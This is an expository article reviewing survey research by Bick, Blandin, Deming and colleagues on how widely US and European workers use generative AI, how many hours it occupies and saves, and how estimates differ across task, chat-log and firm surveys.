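The word "rapid" in the title *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* refers to how many people used AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The original figures show little growth during 2024. Overall use was 38.0 percent in the June pilot and 39.4 percent in August, and the share of workers using AI in a given week was 24.2 percent in August and 21.7 percent in November. The paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2026, after four revisions as a working paper.

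### From users to hours

An adoption rate counts someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week the same as someone who works with it all day. To measure intensity, the team asked people how many days they had used AI at work in the previous week and for how long on those days. In August, 23 percent of users reported less than 15 minutes a day, 52 percent between 15 minutes and an hour, and 25 percent more than an hour.

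Because people chose from ranges, their answers give only a lower and an upper limit on the time they spent using AI. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several days but not all of them, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That person used AI for at least half an hour (two days of 15 minutes), or 1.3 percent of the working week, and at most four hours (four days of one hour), or 10 percent.

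In November, Bick and colleagues offered more detailed answer choices, which separated people who had used AI on one day from those who had used it on several. They found that the 21.7 percent of workers who had used generative AI at work in the previous week did so for between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their hours. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all work hours that involved generative AI, which was between 1.3 and 5.4 percent.

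The range was 0.5 to 3.5 percent in the first draft, and Blandin put it at 1 to 9 percent in the November 2024 interview with Vanderbilt University. Both ranges came from the August wave, so the difference presumably comes from how the team converted answers into hours. The October 2025 revision gives 1 to 7 percent for late 2024. By all four estimates, AI was involved in only a small part of American work, but the highest upper limit is more than twice the lowest.

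### From saved hours to output

In the November wave, the team also estimated how much time generative AI saved its users, which is different from how long they spent using it. The team reminded users how many hours they had worked in the previous week and asked how many more they would have needed to complete the same amount of work without access to generative AI. A third said an hour or less, 26 percent said two hours, 20 percent said three, and 20 percent said four or more.

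The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a post by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reported that workers who used generative AI saved an average of 5.4 percent of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. By this measure, someone who works 40 hours and would have needed two more without AI has saved 5 percent. Across the whole workforce, including people who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent of all hours. In a group of 100 people who each work 40 hours, for example, about 26 would use AI for their job, and together they would save about 56 of the group's 4,000 hours.

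These are people's own guesses about a hypothetical week without AI. The possible answers ranged from less than one additional hour to more than four (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*). Nobody could answer that AI had slowed them down, for example because they had to correct its mistakes. Leaving out that answer is more likely to make the average too high than too low.

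To get from saved time to output, the team used a standard model of the economy in which production depends on labor and capital, such as machines and buildings. The percentage increase in output is approximately

(1 − α) × (Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ ℓᵢwᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the hours worker i saves in a week, ℓᵢ is the hours worked, wᵢ is the hourly wage, and 1 − α is labor's share of production costs. The formula weights hours by wages because an hour saved by a highly paid worker should add more output than an hour saved by a poorly paid one. Suppose two people each work 40 hours. One earns $40 an hour and saves two hours, while the other earns $20 an hour and saves none. Together they save 2.5 percent of their hours, or 3.3 percent when the hours are weighted by wages. AI users earned more than average, so weighting by wages raised the savings from 1.4 percent to 1.9 percent. Multiplying by a labor share of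 0.57 gives a 1.1 percent increase in output.

The calculation assumes that people spend all the time they save on additional work in the same job, and that this work is as valuable as the rest. It also assumes that wages reflect what people produce, that workers can substitute for one another, and that capital and paid hours stay the same. The first assumption is the most doubtful. If employers don't know that a task has become quicker, workers may take the saved time as a break, which makes them better off but adds nothing to output. This point appears in the St. Louis Fed post, along with a warning that the gains might not show up in productivity statistics.

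To check the result against experiments, the team took the middle of its range for hours of use and calculated that AI made workers 33 percent more productive in each hour they used it. This was close to an average of 27 percent in several randomized studies, but the match depends heavily on choosing the middle. Without the wage weights, workers saved 1.4 percent of their hours and spent 1.3 to 5.4 percent using AI, so an hour with AI saved anywhere from 16 to 65 minutes. In occupations where the share of hours spent using AI was 10 points higher, time savings were only 1.7 points higher, which also points to a smaller effect.

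The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu had combined experimental results with predictions of which tasks AI would affect, and estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.7 percent over ten years. Bick, Blandin and Deming arrived at a similar figure, but they were estimating the gain already possible at the level of use in late 2024, which implies that productivity could rise much faster.

In the November 2024 interview with Vanderbilt University, Blandin said AI could become pervasive in the economy if it kept spreading as the PC and the internet had. He thought this would probably raise productivity and living standards for many people, but could hurt workers whose jobs became unnecessary. He hoped the data would help governments design policies to encourage the gains or protect particular workers. The 2024 results include an estimate of only the gains. Because the model holds everyone's working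 hours fixed, it cannot show what happens to people who lose their jobs.

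## Counting AI use by task, country and firm (August 2025 to late 2026)

Since August 2024, the RPS has included questions about generative AI every three months. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, reported that 54.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, 10 percentage points more than a year earlier. In the same post, they announced Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a public website that they update with new survey waves.

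In their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using AI for their job rose from 37.4 percent in August 2025 to 40.7 percent in November, 43.4 percent in February 2026 and 45.2 percent in May. It fell to 40.5 percent in August 2026. The share of work hours spent using AI fell from 6.3 percent in May (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*) to 5.3 percent in August. Time savings hardly changed, going from 2.2 to 2.1 percent of all hours.

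As of October 28, 2026, the tracker included no explanation for the fall, and August was still its latest wave. Chance alone probably does not explain it. Each wave includes roughly 3,700 workers, and in simple random samples of that size the rate would rarely move by more than 2.3 points by chance. The survey weights widen that margin, but probably not to 4.7 points. Summer holidays are not an obvious cause either, because the rate rose by more than 2 points between May and August 2025. The likelier explanations are a real decline or a change in who answered.

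Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that users spent about 14 percent of their working time with AI in May and 13 percent in August, so most of the fall in hours came from having fewer users. In August, users saved about 5 percent of their hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) similarly reports that about a third of these workers said AI had cut one to two hours from their tasks.

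### Which tasks people use it for

In August 2025, the team began asking about individual tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher of Vanderbilt, is based on four waves of answers from nearly 14,000 workers.

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 2,000 detailed tasks, too many to show each respondent. Respondents first type in their job title, and the software suggests matches from more than 40,000 titles. Those who don't pick one get a list of the five most likely occupations. Respondents then see the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to O*NET's ratings, and mark the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use AI also mark the tasks they regularly use it for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it.

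Bick and colleagues describe the result as "widespread but shallow." More than 80 percent of occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but only about 16 percent have rates above 70 percent. No task exceeds 70 percent, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks exceed 50 percent. Computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of any occupation, at 87.3 percent, and animal caretakers the lowest, at 5.3 percent. Among tasks, AI use is highest for reading documents for technical information, at 61.3 percent, and nobody reported using it to drive a truck.

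The rankings are fairly stable from wave to wave, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for tasks. People may not notice AI that is built into other software, so the team regards its rates of AI use as a lower bound.

The questions are about help with a task, so they don't measure how much work people hand over entirely. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* comes closer to measuring this. In July 2026, the research organization surveyed 1,106 workers from a randomly recruited panel. The work they most often handed to AI was data analysis, but only 7.1 percent of them had handed it over.

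Task data matter because the effect of AI on output depends on where people use it. In the team's model, the percentage gain in output is

Σ ωₜaₜgₜ

where ωₜ is the share of all work that consists of task t, aₜ is the task's adoption rate, and gₜ is the productivity gain for people who use AI for it. If a task makes up 2 percent of all work, half the people doing it use AI, and AI makes them 30 percent more productive, output rises by 0.3 percent. The survey provides ω and a, although it counts how many people do a task and not how long they spend on it. Bick and colleagues leave g to experiments and future work, so they do not calculate a total.

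Exposure scores are predictions related to g, and the survey can be used to check them against actual use. Bick and colleagues say the scores explain 5 to 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, but their charts also include a 2018 measure of exposure to machine learning that explains less than 1 percent. For tasks, they tested three versions of the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which explain 7 to 44 percent. The versions that assume more capable AI explain more. All three date from the time of GPT-4, and the same method gives notably different scores with newer models.

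Some of the predictions are far off. One of the better scores predicts that 54 percent of receptionists use AI, but 7.6 percent do. For medical secretaries, the prediction is 61 percent and the actual rate is 16.8 percent. Special education teachers, however, use AI almost twice as much as predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules limit AI use among office staff, while people with more freedom in their jobs find their own uses for it. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

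A few of the surprises may be flukes. The reported rate of AI use among construction equipment operators is 60.7 percent, three times the prediction. The team included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and in a sample of 20, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points. Occupations with large sampling errors also tend to show up in a list of the biggest gaps between reported and predicted use.

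### What chat logs show

Researchers at AI companies sample users' conversations with their products and use software to assign each one to an O*NET task. Bick and colleagues compared the survey with such studies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, using 332 groups of tasks. Deming also co-authored the OpenAI study.

The companies' figures correlate only weakly with the survey (0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft) and with each other (0.08 to 0.38).

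Editing is the clearest example of the problem. More than 15 percent of the OpenAI chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents," but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Many other people edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. Similarly, if an economics professor asks ChatGPT to help analyze data, the correct O*NET task is research in the professor's field. Software that classifies the chat without knowing the person's occupation will probably file it under data analysis. Chats from many different jobs are therefore assigned to a few general tasks. The ten largest groups account for 46 to 61 percent of AI use in the chat logs, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

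This is misclassification only by O*NET's rules. People may well ask AI for a great deal of editing, as the logs indicate. But when researchers use the logs to work out which occupations use AI, as several studies of AI and employment have done with Anthropic's data, they count an accountant's request for editing as AI use by editors.

Classification explains only part of the disagreement between the survey and the companies' data. A person who sends 50 messages about one report is counted 50 times in OpenAI's data but marks the task once in the survey. The OpenAI and Anthropic samples also excluded accounts provided by employers, and the survey covered only each worker's ten main tasks. When Bick and colleagues grouped the tasks into nine broad categories, the correlation with the survey rose to 0.58 for OpenAI and 0.56 for Anthropic, but only to 0.20 for Microsoft.

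### Why people in the same job differ

The task someone is doing explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 percent, and accounting for individual workers raises it to 44 percent. Some people use AI for much of their work and others for very little, even when they do the same tasks.

Bick and colleagues think learning is one reason. In their model, people use AI for a task if the gain outweighs the effort of getting started, and experience with one task reduces that effort for others. Someone who has learned to use a chatbot for writing reports needs less effort to start using it for budgeting.

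They tested this in three ways. The simplest was to compare current users by experience. People who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. But enthusiasts start earlier and would probably use AI for more tasks anyway.

The other tests try to get around this by using the mix of tasks in a person's job. Suppose two people both schedule meetings, but one also analyzes data, which many people do with AI, while the other inspects equipment, which few do. If learning carries over, the person who analyzes data should be more likely to use AI for scheduling too. Bick and colleagues estimate that using AI for an extra 10 percent of a person's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points. By the same method, they estimate that using AI at work raises the chance of using it at home by 50 percentage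 points, with a margin of error of about 25.

These estimates hold only if people whose tasks suit AI are not already keener on it than others. The team compared people only within about two dozen broad occupational groups, because tasks vary too little within detailed occupations for the method to work. In a group as broad as management, people who analyze data may well like software more than those who don't. Employers could also produce the same pattern without any learning, for example by buying AI for their analysts, who can then use it for their other tasks.

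Bick and colleagues acknowledge that no single test is decisive. They have good evidence that AI use varies from person to person, and weaker evidence that it spreads through learning. If it does, people should use AI more as they gain experience, but average weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. New users may have pulled the average down, so following the same people over time would be a better test.

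### Europe and the United States

Employers have a larger role in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI use in seven countries. Bick, Blandin and Deming wrote it with two economists in Berlin, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Jonas Jessen, and presented it at a Brookings Institution conference. They adapted the RPS for the US, Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, and ran it through a different online panel. About 5,000 workers per country answered in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in January and February 2026.

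In 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32 percent in the six European countries. Britain had the highest European rate, at 36 percent, and Italy the lowest, at 26 percent. The gap in hours was wider, with Americans spending 5.2 percent of their work hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap in adoption grew between the two rounds, as the American rate rose by 3.6 percentage points while the German, French and Italian rates rose by about a point or less.

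Bick and colleagues then calculated how much of the gap comes from differences between countries' workers and firms. They took the US relationship between AI use and characteristics such as education, occupation and firm size, and applied it to each European country's mix of workers. Pooling both rounds, they found an average gap of 10.9 points, of which differences in the mix explain 6.1 points, or 55 percent. These differences explain Sweden's whole gap. Britain's mix favors AI use slightly more than America's, so adjusting for it widens the British gap.

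Much of the rest is associated with management. People whose employers reward good performance and deal with poor performance are more likely to use AI, and their employers are more likely to encourage it. Raffaella Sadun, in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, noted that encouragement accounts for 80 percent of the gap that remains after adjusting for the mix of workers and firms. Access to AI tools also predicts use, but training does not. As in the 2024 survey, the direction of causation is uncertain.

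Workers' estimates imply time savings of 2.3 percent of all hours in the US and 1.4 percent in Europe. The team also found in official statistics that American industries with 10 points more AI use had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. They found a similar pattern in Europe, but not in the years before 2020.

The size of this relationship is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. If it did, a 43 percent adoption rate would imply more than 12 percent extra output per hour, about five times what workers' time savings suggest. Industries that use a lot of AI probably grew faster for other reasons too. Bick and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect.

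They found no clear link between AI use and employment in either region. That is a much weaker finding than the headline of Potts's (2026) article on the task study, *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. The task study does not estimate job losses, and industry totals could hide losses in particular occupations.

### How many firms use AI

In 2024, the Census Bureau found far lower AI use among firms than the RPS did among workers, and Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded that many workers had started using AI on their own. They have since largely changed their minds. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a St. Louis Fed post with the same five authors as *Mind the Gap*, attributes most of the difference to the wording of the Census question.

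Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services." A company that used it only for marketing or accounting could truthfully answer no. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. In early 2025, 20 percent of firms in the European Union used at least one, but only 4 percent used AI for production. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question to cover "any of its business functions," and the American rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent.

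That jump is good evidence that the old question missed a lot, but it does not fully support the post's claim that the disconnect between workers and firms was "mostly illusory." Bick and colleagues had used the European pattern to project that 34 percent of American firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice what the new question found. In a note, they say that projecting from the latest production figure would give 45 percent. The remaining difference may come from the European list of technologies, which reminds people of uses they might forget, but this is a guess.

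*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with two other surveys from late 2025, the RPS and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which is conducted among executives.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| RPS | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
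| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firms use language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firms use any AI | 78% |

The rates differ mainly because a few large firms employ most people. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of firms but have 56 percent of the jobs. If only those firms used AI, the Census method would give a rate of about 1 percent and the Atlanta Fed's method 56 percent. The RPS rate could be anywhere below 56 percent, because not everyone in such a firm uses AI. Allen considers the RPS the best source for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the executive survey an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools.

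The 78 percent may be too high even for that purpose. Bick and colleagues point out that without weighting by employment it is still 69 percent, far above the Census figure. The sample contains too many large firms, and executives answer questions about their own AI use before those about the firm, which may influence their answers. The Richmond Fed's podcast episode *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) reports that a similar survey of chief financial officers gave about 58 percent.

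### Disagreement among worker surveys

Surveys of workers also differ, partly because they ask about different periods. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup found that half of US employees used AI at work at some point in the year, while 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. In November 2025, 35 percent of workers in the RPS had used generative AI in the previous week. That is higher than Gallup's 28 percent, possibly because some people who use AI only once a month happened to have used it that week.

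The direction of change is harder to reconcile. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a survey by Hartley and co-authors found a decline in use at work, while Gallup and the RPS showed it rising toward 50 percent. In August 2026, the RPS also showed a decline, its first since November 2024. The surveys agree on how often people use generative AI. In December 2025, Hartley and co-authors found that 33 percent of workers who used it did so daily, and the RPS figures for November imply about 30 percent.
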